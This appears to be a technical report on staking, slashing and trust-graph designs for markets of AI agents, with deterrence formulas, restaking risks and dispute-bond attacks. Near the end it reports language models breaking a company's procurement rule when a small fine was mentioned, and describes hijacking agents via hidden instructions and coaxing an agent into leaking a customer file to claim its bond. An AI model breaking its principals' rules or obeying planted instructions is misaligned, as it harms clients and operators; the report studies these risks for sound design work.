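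Stannat and colleagues also revisit an older impossibility result by Seuken and Parkes, who concluded that an attacker could always get work from others without doing any in return. The result applied to any reputation rule that gives some credit for every chain of reported work, ignores identities with no connections, and doesn't depend on names. Stannat and colleagues argue that the real work an attacker does for honest agents to get connected has to be counted, and that the result no longer holds when it is. They then prove new impossibility results under stronger conditions on how a rule responds to reports. So a rule based on relationships could still resist Sybil attacks, but it has to make fake identities share the trust their operator earned instead of each receiving all of it.

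One way to do this is to use up a link's capacity whenever someone relies on the link. AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this idea to payments between AI agents. Among the earlier systems they cite, Ostra used it to limit unwanted messages, SumUp to limit the influence of votes, and Bazaar to limit fraud in online marketplaces. SumUp is closest to the problem of stake-weighted influence because it limits how many votes an attacker can cast through links to honest users.

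### How AgentValve works

AgentValve records trust as a network of one-way links. A link from agent A to agent B with a capacity of $10 means A is willing to risk $10 with B. Agents that trust A can also reach B through that link.

1. At the start, the designers choose some agents as TrustRoots, which they assume to be honest, and give them links of limited capacity to other agents.
2. A new provider can buy a link from a TrustRoot. A non-refundable fee of $10 buys $10 of capacity, as long as the TrustRoot's budget for such links hasn't run out. A new buyer can make its first payment through a TrustRoot without having a link of its own.
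3. To pay a provider, a client looks for one or more paths with enough free capacity. Anyone can run the search on an ordinary computer. A smart contract then checks the proposed route.
4. If the route is valid, the contract sends the money to the provider and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link along the way. No other payment can use that capacity in the meantime.
5. The client then reports on the service. A good report frees the capacity and also adds the value of the payment to the client's direct link to the provider. A neutral report only frees the capacity. A bad report destroys it. If the client says nothing before a deadline, the contract treats this as a neutral report.

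The limit on losses follows from the reservations. Suppose two honest agents each have a $10 link to an attacker, and these are the only links from honest agents to any of the attacker's names. Every payment from an honest client to the attacker has to cross one of the two links, so at most $20 can be at risk at any moment. More formally, if H is the set of honest agents and A is the set of all the attacker's identities,

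possible loss at time t ≤ total capacity of the links from H to A at time t

The right-hand side doesn't change if the attacker creates 10,000 more names, links them to one another for millions of dollars, or has them exchange positive reports. The same formula applies however the attacker arranges its names, so nobody has to work out which names are the attacker's.

A malicious buyer could also pay through a chain of honest agents and then file a false bad report to destroy the capacity between them. To start the chain, the attacker needs a link from one of its identities to an honest agent, which it can create only by paying an honest agent and giving a good report. The false report uses up that link too. If paths are limited to H links, the attacker can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of capacity between honest agents for every dollar it has paid to honest agents. But the attack can cost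 less than this ratio suggests, because some of those dollars bought useful services and a provider might refund others.

### What AgentValve assumes

The limit depends on how well honest agents judge whom to trust. If they extend $1 million of trust to an attacker, the attacker can take $1 million. An attacker can also earn trust by working honestly. A provider that completes $1,000 of work and gets good reports adds $1,000 to its incoming links, and can then cheat its clients for that amount. An attacker can therefore still build a record on small jobs and then cheat, but faking the record with its own money no longer helps, because payments between its identities don't create links from honest agents.

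Zhang and colleagues point out that their formula limits the loss at any one moment, not the total over time. If a client doesn't notice bad work before the deadline, the capacity becomes free and the provider can cheat again. The protocol also doesn't compensate anyone, since the provider gets the money immediately and a bad report only prevents later losses. A task bond could provide compensation, since a slashed bond can go to the client.

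The TrustRoots are another central power. They don't need to approve each newcomer, but someone has to choose them, set their budgets and trust them to stay honest. The whole network is also public, because anyone must be able to search it for paths. Anyone can therefore see which agents have paid one another, how much, and whether the buyer was satisfied. A company might rather show its documents to one directory than make its suppliers public.

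### The tests

To build a realistic network, Zhang and colleagues collected 491,079 Ethereum transactions made by owners of registered agents between 29 January and 2 August 2026. Most involved somebody who didn't own an agent. After filtering, 12,527 payments remained between 1,055 owners, who were joined by 1,628 links. The median link had a capacity of about $12 at the exchange rate in the paper. They treated each payment as if it had ended with a good report, which is a generous assumption because nobody knows what the payments were for.

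In the test with up to 10,000 fake identities, AgentValve's limit held, while losses under two simple scoring systems that count everyone's good reports grew in proportion to the number of identities. This adds little evidence beyond the theorem, because the test kept the links from honest agents fixed. Testing whether real attackers can persuade honest agents to create such links would be much more informative.

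The tests of whether honest agents can still trade are more informative. Only 1.8% of possible client-provider pairs in the Ethereum network had any path between them. Among 100 requests between connected pairs, the system could carry half when it allowed eight paths of up to ten links each, and 13 when it allowed a single path of at most two links. For 44 of the requests, the network didn't have enough capacity whatever the limits. A working system would presumably have more links from its TrustRoots, but on this evidence two randomly chosen agents usually couldn't trade.

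The network also depended heavily on a few relationships. Removing the most central link disconnected about 12% of the connected pairs, and removing the five most central links disconnected about 30%. The agents at either end of such links could become powerful intermediaries, which is another way for influence to concentrate.

Larger and denser networks performed much better. In an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six links each, the system carried all 100 test requests under the looser limits. It is unclear whether real agent markets will resemble that network, because the researchers drew the capacities at random, whereas real trade often concentrates around a few large buyers and sellers.

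The system is fairly cheap to run. On a local copy of Ethereum, a payment over one direct link cost between $0.04 and $0.21, depending on fee levels. That is about three times as much as an ordinary token transfer, while a payment over a path of eight links cost about eight times as much. Most payments would probably go over a direct link, since 87% of those in the Ethereum data went to somebody the payer had paid before.

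AgentValve reduces the role of wealth only partly. The capacity bought from a TrustRoot is proportional to the fee, so $10,000 buys a thousand times as much as $10, if the budget allows it. The links that come from good reports also grow with the client's spending, which gives big buyers more say over who is trusted. But a provider doesn't have to lock up capital for every job. One that starts with $10 of capacity can reuse it and add to it after each satisfied client, so a poor operator with a good agent can grow through its work. A rich operator with a bad agent can still buy capacity, but it loses some each time an honest client reports bad work.

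## How large must a stake be to deter misconduct?

Dividing both sides of the condition p × λ × S ≥ G by pλ gives the smallest stake that deters an operator:

S ≥ G / (pλ)

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) traces the reasoning behind deterrent stakes to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime, in which rational actors obey a rule when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the expected benefit. The likelihood and size of a penalty are interchangeable in this model, so a market that catches half as many cheats can compensate by doubling the penalty. But operators have to put up a stake before the work starts, whereas courts collect fines only from people they convict. Poor detection therefore raises the amount that every honest operator has to lock up.

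### AgentCity's multiplier

The fraction 1/(pλ) is the number of dollars an operator must stake for each dollar it could gain by cheating. For AgentCity's task stakes, with p = 0.805 and λ = 0.33, it is

1 / (0.805 × 0.33) ≈ 3.8

A worker that could gain $100 by cheating would have to lock about $376.

The detection probability is an average of Ruan and Zhang's estimates for AgentCity's three-agent check, which are 87.5% with three honest agents, 75% with two and zero with one. If each agent colludes with a probability of 12%, all three are honest 68.1% of the time and exactly two are honest 27.9% of the time, which gives

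p = 0.681 × 0.875 + 0.279 × 0.75 ≈ 0.805

These inputs are assumptions. Ruan and Zhang put an honest agent's chance of noticing a subtle manipulation between 33% and 67% and use the midpoint, but they give no measurements to support this range. At 33%, p would be 0.63 and the multiplier 4.8. At 67%, p would be 0.91 and the multiplier 3.3.

The average also seems too generous because it includes the case in which all three agents are honest, which can't occur if the cheat is one of them. Detection is then possible only if both of the other agents are honest, so p is 0.88² × 0.75, or 0.58, and the multiplier rises to 5.2. Fake identities raise it much further. If the operator controls half of a pool of 100 agents, the other two agents are both honest only about a quarter of the time, so p falls to 0.19 and the multiplier rises to 16.

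| Detection probability (p) | Stake per $1 of gain, λ = 0.33 | Stake per $1 of gain, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $3.37 | $1.11 |
| 0.805 | $3.76 | $1.24 |
| 0.5 | $6.06 | $2 |
| 0.2 | $15.15 | $5 |
| 0.01 | $303 | $100 |

Ruan and Zhang's estimates for different kinds of misconduct cover this whole range and more. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints catches nearly every substituted output, but almost never catches an output with the right format and the wrong meaning. Human reviewers would notice 70% to 90% of outputs with the wrong meaning, but only 20% to 40% of cases in which an agent manipulates its use of computing resources. A single multiplier for all misconduct would therefore set the stake too high for some offences and far too low for others.

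The value of λ is a design choice, and AgentCity's draft code doesn't keep it constant. Most of the listed penalties are fixed amounts, such as 100 units when a task fails after the monitoring module has frozen it, or 500 when an agent runs different code from the code it registered. A 100-unit penalty is a third of a 300-unit stake but a tenth of a 1,000-unit stake. With fixed penalties, raising the stake therefore lowers λ proportionally without strengthening the deterrent. If p is 0.805, a 100-unit penalty deters gains of up to about 80 units. The size of the stake matters only when an agent's fault aborts a mission, because the agent then loses its whole stake.

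The required stake is smaller if a cheat that is caught also loses its gain. It then collects G only when it escapes detection, so the condition becomes

p × λ × S ≥ (1 − p) × G

*BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for training groups of agents that post stakes, uses a version of this with full slashing, in which p must exceed G/(S + G). If the stake equals the gain, catching slightly more than half of all cheats is enough, whereas the simple condition would require catching every one. In the broker's example, holding the fee in escrow reduces the required stake from $200 to $80. A worker that fakes the run gets $120 half the time and loses its stake the other half, so it makes $60 − S/2 on average. At S = $80, that is $20, the same as its profit from honest work.

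### When the worker can cheat again

The formula assumes the operator cheats once. An operator that sells answers from a language model may handle thousands of queries under the same stake, and could answer some or all of them with a cheaper model than the one clients paid for. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show that a stake large enough to deter cheating on a single job can be too small to deter this repeated cheating.

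Suppose the cheaper model saves $1 per query, the protocol rechecks 1% of queries, and it slashes 20% of the remaining stake each time it catches a substitution. The simple formula requires a stake of $1 / (0.01 × 0.2) = $500. At that stake, cheating on one query saves $1 and carries an expected penalty of $1. But the first slash leaves only $400, so the expected penalty falls to 80 cents while the saving is still $1, and each further slash makes cheating more profitable.

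Shang and colleagues derive the stake that deters a provider from cheating on every query. In the notation used here, it is

S ≥ G/(pλ) + G × δ/(1 − δ)

where δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now. It is below 1 mainly because the provider may leave. The second term is the value of all the savings the provider could still make after the current round, so the stake has to cover a whole career of cheating.

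How much the second term adds depends on what counts as a round. Shang and colleagues use one day and a δ between 0.92 and 0.98. At 0.95, the term adds $19 to the $500 stake, or about 4%. But they also estimate that a provider may answer between 10,000 and a million queries before it leaves. If each query counts as a round and the provider expects to answer 10,000, the required stake is about $10,500. With a stake of only $500, the provider would save about $10,000 by cheating throughout and could lose at most $500.

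Shang and colleagues apply their daily model to three existing designs and calculate that cheating would raise a provider's profit by 5.4% to 8.2% on EigenAI, 2.6% to 3.9% on VeriLLM and 1.5% to 2.5% on Sertn. These figures rely on the designs' parameters and on price differences between models, and are not evidence that anybody cheated. Taking the whole stake at the first offence deters this cheating because the relationship then ends. Requiring the provider to restore its stake after every slash would also deter it, since the expected penalty would no longer shrink. Shang and colleagues instead combine checks that depend on the provider's history, slashing that depends on its reputation, and a delayed release of the stake. In simulations this reduced the profit from cheating by 31% to 54%.

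### A good reputation can raise the temptation

A provider with a good reputation has future business to lose, which should allow a smaller stake. But its clients also trust it with more money, so it can steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model this trade-off for agents that can abandon their identities. In each period, an agent either works honestly or steals part of what its clients have entrusted to it. The model uses these quantities:

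- v is the value of the business the agent handles in a period. It rises with the agent's rating and with the amount of evidence behind that rating, which the authors call maturity.
- θ is the share of v that the agent can steal.
- f is the agent's fee per dollar of business.
- κ is the stake per dollar of business. The agent loses it if it steals.
- a is the cost of locking up one dollar of stake for one period.
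- r is the cost of getting back into the market after a theft.

Stealing brings in θv, minus a lost stake of κv and the re-entry cost r. Honest work brings in fv minus aκv for locking up the stake, before the cost of doing the work well. Leaving out that last cost, stealing is at least as profitable in the current period if

(θ − f − κ(1 − a)) × v ≥ r

The temptation is greatest for the agent with the most business, V. Solving for the stake at which that agent is indifferent gives

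κ = (θ − f − r/V) / (1 − a)

The denominator is 1 − *a* because an extra dollar of stake costs a thief $1 and an honest operator *a* dollars. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline example, *θ* is 0.7, *f* is 0.06, *r* is 0.05 and *V* is 1. If *a* is 0.03, the operator has to stake 61 cents for every dollar its agent handles. The true figure is a little higher because a thief also saves the effort of doing good work.

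In this model the market slashes every thief. If it slashes only a fraction p of them, and the operator pays the re-entry cost either way, the denominator becomes p − a. With AgentCity's p of 0.805, the stake rises to 76 cents per dollar, which is more than the 70 cents the agent could steal. With a p of 0.5, it rises to $1.26. If p falls to a or below, no stake deters theft, because a larger stake costs honest operators, on average, at least as much as it costs thieves.

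The one-period threshold ignores what the agent would earn later by staying honest. If β is the value of a dollar in the next period compared with a dollar now, a permanent fee of f per period is worth f/(1 − β). Gatta and colleagues solve the case in which reputation changes very slowly. They find that, without a stake, temptation grows with reputation whenever

θ > f / (1 − β)

The agent could steal 70 cents of each dollar of regular business. With β at 0.9, that dollar is worth only 60 cents in fees, so gaining clients makes theft more attractive. Raising β to 0.95 increases its worth to $1.20 in fees, which is more than the agent could steal, so a growing reputation makes theft less attractive.

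A modest stake can change an agent's choice when future income already provides most of the deterrent. With the baseline figures, β = 0.9 and a = 0.03, an agent without a stake does better by stealing once its business exceeds about 45% of the maximum. Gatta and colleagues' formula implies that a stake of about 8 cents per dollar would deter it at every level of business, compared with 61 cents under the one-period threshold. The smaller stake is only safe if the operator plans to stay in the market. An operator that intends to leave has no future fees to lose, and a client can't easily tell whether an operator plans to leave.

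A larger stake also reduces an honest operator's income. If a exceeds 1 − β, raising the stake can increase the temptation to steal for an agent with a lot of business. In the slow-reputation case, this doesn't make honest agents steal as long as the cost of locking a dollar is below the fee for handling one. It also seems unusual for a to exceed 1 − β. An operator that discounts the next period's income by 5% would have to lose more than 5% by locking up its money for that period, which is a lot if a period is a week.

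To test the results beyond the slow-reputation case, Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically on a 300-by-300 grid of ratings and maturity levels. Theft was generally profitable in fewer combinations when the stake was larger or the agent more patient. The slow-reputation formula became less accurate as ratings changed faster. Theft was also profitable in fewer cases when the agent had to restart under a new name than when it kept its old one, because a damaged identity keeps the maturity of its record. This is consistent with AgentCity's score, which falls only from 0.95 to 0.86 after a $10,000 theft.

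The paper uses illustrative parameters rather than estimates from a market. It also finds that a higher stake gives honest agents less reason to spend money on quality, because it makes new business less profitable. It therefore recommends the smallest stake that prevents theft.

### One stake behind several jobs

A stake large enough to deter misconduct on each job alone may be too small when it backs all of them at once. *Robust Restaking Networks* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2024) studies this problem in restaking, where validators use the same tokens to back several services. It defines an attack as a group of validators and a set of services where the group controls enough of the stake behind each service to corrupt it, and the total profit from doing so exceeds the group's total stake.

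In one example, three validators with one unit of stake each can corrupt four services for a total gain of four units. They lose their three units of stake and come out one ahead. A client that looks at only one service would see that corrupting it gains one unit, and might think a few units of stake were ample protection. To find the danger, the client would have to consider every combination of services the same validators could attack, which becomes computationally hard when there are many services.

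Even a service with more than enough stake of its own can be put at risk when a validator that doesn't back it fails. Suppose three validators have one unit of stake each, and each pair of them backs one of three services. Corrupting a service yields one unit and requires both of its validators, so each service has twice as much stake behind it as the profit from corrupting it. If one validator loses its stake because of a software error, the other two can corrupt all three services, including the one the failed validator didn't back, for a profit of three units and a loss of two.

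Durvasula and Roughgarden recommend a buffer. If the stake of every group able to carry out an attack exceeds the profit by a fraction γ, and an accident wipes out a fraction ψ of all stake, the total loss after any chain of attacks is at most

(1 + 1/γ) × ψ

With a 10% buffer, a sudden loss of 0.1% of the stake can cause a total loss of at most 1.1%. With a 1% buffer, the limit for the same initial loss is 10.1%. No better general guarantee is possible. However, *How much should you pay for restaking security?* (2024) argues that requiring the same buffer everywhere is often a very inefficient way to prevent chain reactions, and can make it hard for services to profit.

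An accident could easily hit many AI agents' stakes at once, because agents from different operators may run on the same model and make the same mistake. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) compares how such failures affect separate and shared stakes. If each service has its own stake, spreading money across services reduces risk, but it can't remove the risk of failures they have in common. If the services share a stake, each added service increases the exposure, much as borrowing to invest does for an investor.

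The simplest precaution is to reserve a separate part of the stake for each open job. Public records make this easy to enforce within one market, but an operator could still pledge the same money elsewhere unless the contract holding it prevents that.

### Gains, prices and harms outside the formula

Setting the stake requires an estimate of G, and the price of the job can be a poor guide. If a rival offers the worker in the broker's example $10,000 to corrupt the pricing model, G is at least $10,000 for a job that pays $120. With p at 0.5 and full slashing, the stake would have to be more than $20,000. The operator might also profit in another market, for instance by betting against the shares of a company its agent is about to harm. The adjudicator usually won't know about any of these gains.

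The formal models mostly leave aside the problem of estimating how much an agent can gain from misconduct. Shang and colleagues calculate the gain from the price difference between two models. Gatta and colleagues assume that an agent can't steal more than the value of the business it handles. Durvasula and Roughgarden take the profit from each attack as given and call developing tools to estimate it an important open problem.

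A stake can also lose value while it is locked. If an operator deposits $200 in a token and the price drops by 40%, the operator has only $120 left to lose. With p at 0.5, the stake then deters gains of up to $60, instead of $100. If the price may fall by a fraction d before the job is settled, the initial stake has to be

S ≥ G / (pλ(1 − d))

Misconduct may itself cause the staked token's price to fall. If the token belongs to the market in which the agent works, news of a large fraud could make it nearly worthless, so forfeiting the stake would add little to the operator's loss. The operator could even bet on the crash in advance. Gatta and colleagues suggest that markets could reduce the cost of staking by using illiquid tokens or assets with few other uses. Such assets are cheaper for honest operators to lock up, but they are hard to value and to sell in a crisis. A stablecoin avoids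 most of the price risk but is more expensive to lock up because it has many other uses.

Finally, the harm can be far larger than the gain. Suppose that on each job, an agent with access to a client's database has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying it, causing $1 million in damage, unless its operator pays $5 for a safety check. The check is worth paying for because it prevents an expected $100 of damage. But even if an adjudicator punishes every accident, an operator who skips the check will be slashed only once in 10,000 jobs on average. With a $200 stake, the expected penalty is two cents per job, so the operator still saves money by skipping the check. The stake would have to be at least $5 / 0.0001 = $50,000 to remove that incentive.

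An operator can lose no more than its stake unless someone can make it pay for the rest of the damage. A $50,000 stake will not deter an attacker that values $1 million of damage to a competitor at more than $50,000.

A stake too small to deter everybody can still reduce losses. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) models a blockchain that buys cryptographic proofs from suppliers, some of which may deliberately fail to deliver. In one example, a stake worth 5% of the damage from a failed delivery reduced the expected loss by 47.5%. In another example with much smaller damage, a stake of the same relative size reduced the expected loss by only 4.5%. The mechanism is effective partly because it slashes suppliers together, so a supplier can lose its stake even if it delivered. According to the paper, this is practical only if the stakes are small.

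### Whom does the threat deter?

The formula describes an operator that compares gains and losses, but the agent choosing the actions is a language model, which owns nothing and may have no stable preference about its operator's money. A stake's direct influence on the model depends on whether the model has information about the penalty and how that information affects its actions.

Few experiments have tested this. In the closest one, Okamoto and colleagues had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. An environmental regulation called for certified suppliers, but the cheapest of these charged $5,200, while the cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800 and delivered sooner. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what the model knew about enforcement, and repeated each combination 25 times. The company would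 pay any fine, just as an agent's operator loses the stake when it is slashed.

Breaking the rule saved $2,400. The small fine was also $2,400, with an "unlikely" audit, so paying it was cheaper on average than obeying. The large fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, which made obeying cheaper as long as the chance of being fined was above one in three. Several models obeyed less often when they were told about the small fine than when they heard of no fine at all:

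| Model | Rule as a command, no fine | Rule as a command, small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |

These are five of the most affected models. With neutral wording, the small fine lowered compliance in six of the twelve models. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% under the large fine when the rule was a command, but was only 18% under the same fine when the rule was described as not mandatory. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash mostly obeyed regardless of the fine.

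Okamoto and colleagues compare the result to a study of daycare centres, in which parents arrived late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price. Another explanation is that the models assumed a serious penalty when the prompt didn't mention one, so describing a small and unlikely penalty weakened the deterrent. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit always rose together. Either way, a stake that is too small might make some agents behave worse than they would with no stake. The researchers advise operators of such models to leave the size of the penalty out of the instructions. Hiding the amount is harder when the stake is on a public blockchain, where an agent can look it up.

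The result for a single combination also has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and more capable models may react differently.

Experiments with games in which players can pay to punish one another have produced conflicting results. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), groups of four played ten rounds of a game about contributing to a common pool. Human players usually contribute more once they can punish free-riders, but the language models did not, whatever their size. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) reports the opposite in a preliminary study, in which agents with assigned strategies switched to cooperative ones when the stated cost of punishment was high. Ruan and Zhang also cite a 2025 experiment by Dante, in which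 agents sharing a common resource reached full efficiency with agreements and sanctions but failed when they could only communicate.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), human players punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while language models punished between 0 and 0.88 times. The best models still contributed about as much as people did. The paper casts doubt on whether the models understand deterrence, but a model that rarely punishes others may still respond to the threat of being punished.

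A model can also misunderstand the penalties. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with the goal of keeping their penalties low. When the game was in Vietnamese and the penalties were a tenth of their normal size, Claude 3.5 Haiku apparently misread the scale and tried to maximize its penalties. A larger stake would not deter an agent that makes this kind of mistake.

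These experiments show how models react to descriptions of penalties, which is only one way a stake could work. None of them slashed a deposit belonging to the agent's operator or let an operator change its agent after a loss.

Attackers can also hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a document or web page that it reads. Ruan and Zhang cite a success rate of 84.3% for attacks in one benchmark of agent security. If a hijacked agent breaks the rules, its honest operator loses the stake and the attacker loses nothing. The attacker may even profit if the slashed bond goes to the client, as it does under AgentBond's rule. A dishonest client could hide instructions in its job materials, wait for the agent to follow them, and claim the bond. Raising the stake would make this attack more profitable.

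A stake is therefore most likely to work by changing what the operator does before the agent starts. Okamoto and colleagues found that models' average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. If those rates carried over to jobs with a $200 bond, and adjudicators slashed the full bond for half of all violations, the least compliant model would cost its operator $56.50 per job and the most compliant one $10.50. An operator would then have reason to pay up to $46 more per job for the most compliant model. The operator would have to test the models itself, though, because neither benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would obey.

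## What goes wrong when a stake is too high?

A stake costs an honest operator money even if its agent never breaks a rule. The operator can't use the money while it is locked, and an adjudicator may slash it by mistake. If these costs exceed what the job pays, honest operators are better off declining it.

### The range of workable stakes

Let φ be what an honest operator earns on a job, and k the cost of keeping one dollar locked for as long as the job lasts. If the probability of false slashing is ε, a stake of S costs the operator kS for the locking and an average of ελS for mistaken verdicts. It therefore takes part only if

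φ ≥ (k + ελ) × S

Deterrence requires a stake of at least G/(pλ), so a workable stake has to satisfy

G / (pλ) ≤ S ≤ φ / (k + ελ)

Suppose a worker could gain $1,000 by cheating, adjudicators catch half of all cheats, and slashing takes the whole stake. The stake then has to be at least $2,000 to deter cheating. An honest worker earns $20 per job, and locking up a dollar costs a tenth of a cent, which is about a week's interest at 5% a year. If adjudicators wrongly slash honest workers in 0.5% of jobs, those workers expect to lose money once the stake exceeds $20/0.006, or about $3,333, so any stake from $2,000 up to that amount works. If the error rate is 2%, the ceiling falls to $20/0.021, or about $952, which is below the $2,000 minimum, so no stake can both deter cheats and attract honest workers.

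This calculation is our own, not a published result, and it leaves out operating costs. If computing time cost $10 of the $20, the maximum stake would be only $1,667 even with the lower error rate. That is below the minimum stake, so no stake would work. The calculation also slightly understates the minimum. Honest operators sometimes lose their stakes too, so cheating raises the chance of a slashing by p − ε rather than p, which makes the minimum about $2,020 with the lower error rate.

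Whether any stake works depends on how honest earnings compare with the gain from cheating:

φ/G ≥ (k + ελ) / (pλ)

In the example, honest earnings must be at least 1.2% of the gain from cheating when the error rate is 0.5%, and at least 4.2% when it is 2%. At the higher error rate, clients would have to pay enough for the worker to earn $42 instead of $20. Dividing the work into smaller jobs doesn't help if φ and G shrink together and each small job carries the same risk of a wrong verdict.

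### Who leaves first

As the stake rises, the first honest operators to leave are those with thin profits, expensive capital or work that adjudicators often misjudge. An operator that borrows at 30% a year pays about 0.6 cents a week for each dollar it stakes, while one that uses savings gives up only the 5% a year they would earn. With an error rate of 0.5%, the borrower can afford to stake at most about $1,860, which is less than the $2,000 that deters cheating. An equally good operator with savings can afford the full $2,000.

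A high stake may also drive out careful operators before careless ones. Suppose one operator spends $5 of its $20 on checking each result and another spends nothing. If adjudicators wrongly slash each of them in 0.5% of jobs, the careful operator leaves once the stake exceeds $2,500 and the careless one once it exceeds $3,333. A stake of $3,000 would keep only the careless one. If the checks also reduced the careful operator's risk of a wrong verdict to 0.2%, it could afford a stake of up to $5,000. A high stake therefore favours careful operators only if checking saves them more in slashing losses than it costs.

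An operator that plans to cheat can afford a higher stake than many honest operators can. It earns φ + G and loses λS with probability p, so it breaks even when

S = (φ + G) / (k + pλ) = $1,020 / 0.501 ≈ $2,036

If the error rate is 2%, honest operators leave once the stake passes $952. Between $952 and $2,036, only cheats have a reason to take part. At a stake of $1,500, an honest operator loses an average of $11.50 per job, while a cheat makes $268.50. A market that raises its stake gradually after a few frauds could therefore end up with a higher proportion of cheats.

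### Less reason to do good work

Operators that stay may spend less on quality because, as Gatta and colleagues found, a stake reduces the profit on the extra business that good work brings in. In their baseline example, locking up the 61-cent stake costs about 1.8 cents of the 6-cent fee on each dollar of business, leaving 4.2 cents.

They prove that the quality an honest agent chooses never rises with the stake. The proof assumes that the agent stays honest whatever the stake, so it leaves out any improvement from deterring theft. In their example functions, when ratings change slowly, the best level of quality varies with the remaining fee to the power of two-thirds, so a 61-cent stake would lower it by about a fifth. That rough figure is this report's own calculation, and the functions are illustrations rather than estimates from a market.

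Gatta and colleagues also describe "over-staking", in which holding the stake costs more than the fee, so honest work loses money. Raising the stake could then lead more agents to steal. They leave this case for future work. In their example, the cost of locking up the stake could cause over-staking by itself only if the stake exceeded $2 per dollar of business. However, their formula for honest profit doesn't include false slashing. With a 61-cent stake, a 7% chance of false slashing per period would be enough to make honest work unprofitable. An agent could face that risk if one stake backed fourteen jobs, each job had a 0.5% chance of a wrong verdict, and any wrong verdict cost it the whole stake.

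### False accusations and threats

Adjudicators make some mistakes on their own, but an accuser can also try to mislead them. Suppose a rival uses an unfamiliar name to hire an agent, receives good work and claims it was worthless. If the adjudicator believes the claim, the agent loses its $2,000 stake. Under AgentBond's rule, the rival also collects the money.

Ordinary online markets have the same problem. *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (2021) describes an eBay buyer who claimed to have received an empty box. The person handling the dispute recognised the fraud after finding the same complaint about earlier phone orders in the buyer's history. If the buyer had used a new account for every phone, the handler would have found no earlier complaints.

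A higher stake gives accusers more to gain, so it can raise the error rate ε. Suppose a market sets its stake at $3,000, which is within the workable range for an error rate of 0.5%. If that stake attracts false accusations on 15% of jobs and a tenth of them succeed, the error rate rises to 2%. The highest workable stake then falls to $952, and the $3,000 stake drives honest operators out.

An accuser can also make money by threatening to file a false complaint. If a false accusation has a 10% chance of success, an accused operator with a $2,000 stake can expect to lose $200, plus the cost of defending itself, so it may pay $150 to avoid the accusation. With a $20,000 stake, it might pay almost $2,000. The adjudicator never sees these payments, and an operator that pays once may get another demand under a different name. A threat is less credible if carrying it out would cost the accuser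 money, but somebody who threatens hundreds of operators may be willing to lose a few disputes to frighten the rest.

Besides hiding instructions in the job materials, a client could trick an honest agent into a real fault by influencing it gradually over a conversation. Hu and Rong also warn about this. The client could keep asking the agent to "just send the customer file" until the agent broke a privacy rule, then report it. An accurate adjudicator would convict the agent, and penalties for false accusations wouldn't prevent this, because the accusation is true.

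*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) simulates dishonest claims against bonds that pay for damage caused by agents. The protocol slashed people who inflated their claims when somebody disputed them. When nobody challenged inflated claims, losses rose from 3,782 to 18,853 units, about five times the baseline. When challengers colluded to capture dispute votes, the false-rejection rate was 58%. These are deterministic worst cases, and the simulation doesn't include attackers who adapt to the rules. The simulated bonds could cover at most about ten claims at once, so even a large deposit can run out if many people make claims together.

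### When the richer side can outlast the poorer one

Some rules require both sides of a dispute to post a bond, and a high stake leaves an operator with less money to do so. Suppose an operator has $3,000, of which $2,000 is locked as a stake. A rival files six false complaints under six names with a $200 bond on each, and the operator has to match every bond or lose by default. It can afford only five, so it loses the sixth. Even if it wins the other five, the rival has spent $1,000 to destroy a $2,000 stake.

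The most detailed analyses of this problem concern rollups, which are blockchains that process transactions themselves and report the results to another blockchain, usually Ethereum. Arbitrum One, a large rollup, lets people dispute a reported result for about seven days. As in AgentChain, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step, which Ethereum can check. Ethereum can always identify a false result if the honest side completes the dispute, but an attacker may still win by filing so many false claims that the honest side runs out of money.

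*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arbitrum's current dispute system, designed to prevent attackers from delaying results. The system has run on Ethereum since 12 February 2025. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that an attacker could steal about $10 billion by getting a false result accepted, and that an honest party might have to submit up to 60 transactions in a challenge.

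BoLD resolves disputes at three levels of detail. For each bond an attacker posts at one level, the honest side can be forced to post one at the next level down. The bonds therefore shrink from level to level, so that the attacker has to spend more than the honest side. Arbitrum recommends bonds of 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH. It calculates that an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every $1 the honest side needs, including transaction fees at a time when they are high. An attacker with more than 6.46 times as much money as the honest side could therefore win.

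A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be much safer, but Arbitrum calculates that it would require an opening bond of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion at the exchange rate it used. Even the recommended 3,600 ETH comes to about $9.2 million. Arbitrum therefore lets people pool their money. A claim in BoLD belongs to a version of the chain's history rather than to a person, so strangers can contribute to the bond without trusting one another.

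Pooling seems less promising for most AI agents. Anyone can recompute Arbitrum's history, and everyone with money on the chain has a reason to defend the correct version. But if a client falsely claims that a legal translation was poor, few people could judge the claim, and fewer would risk their savings to defend the translator.

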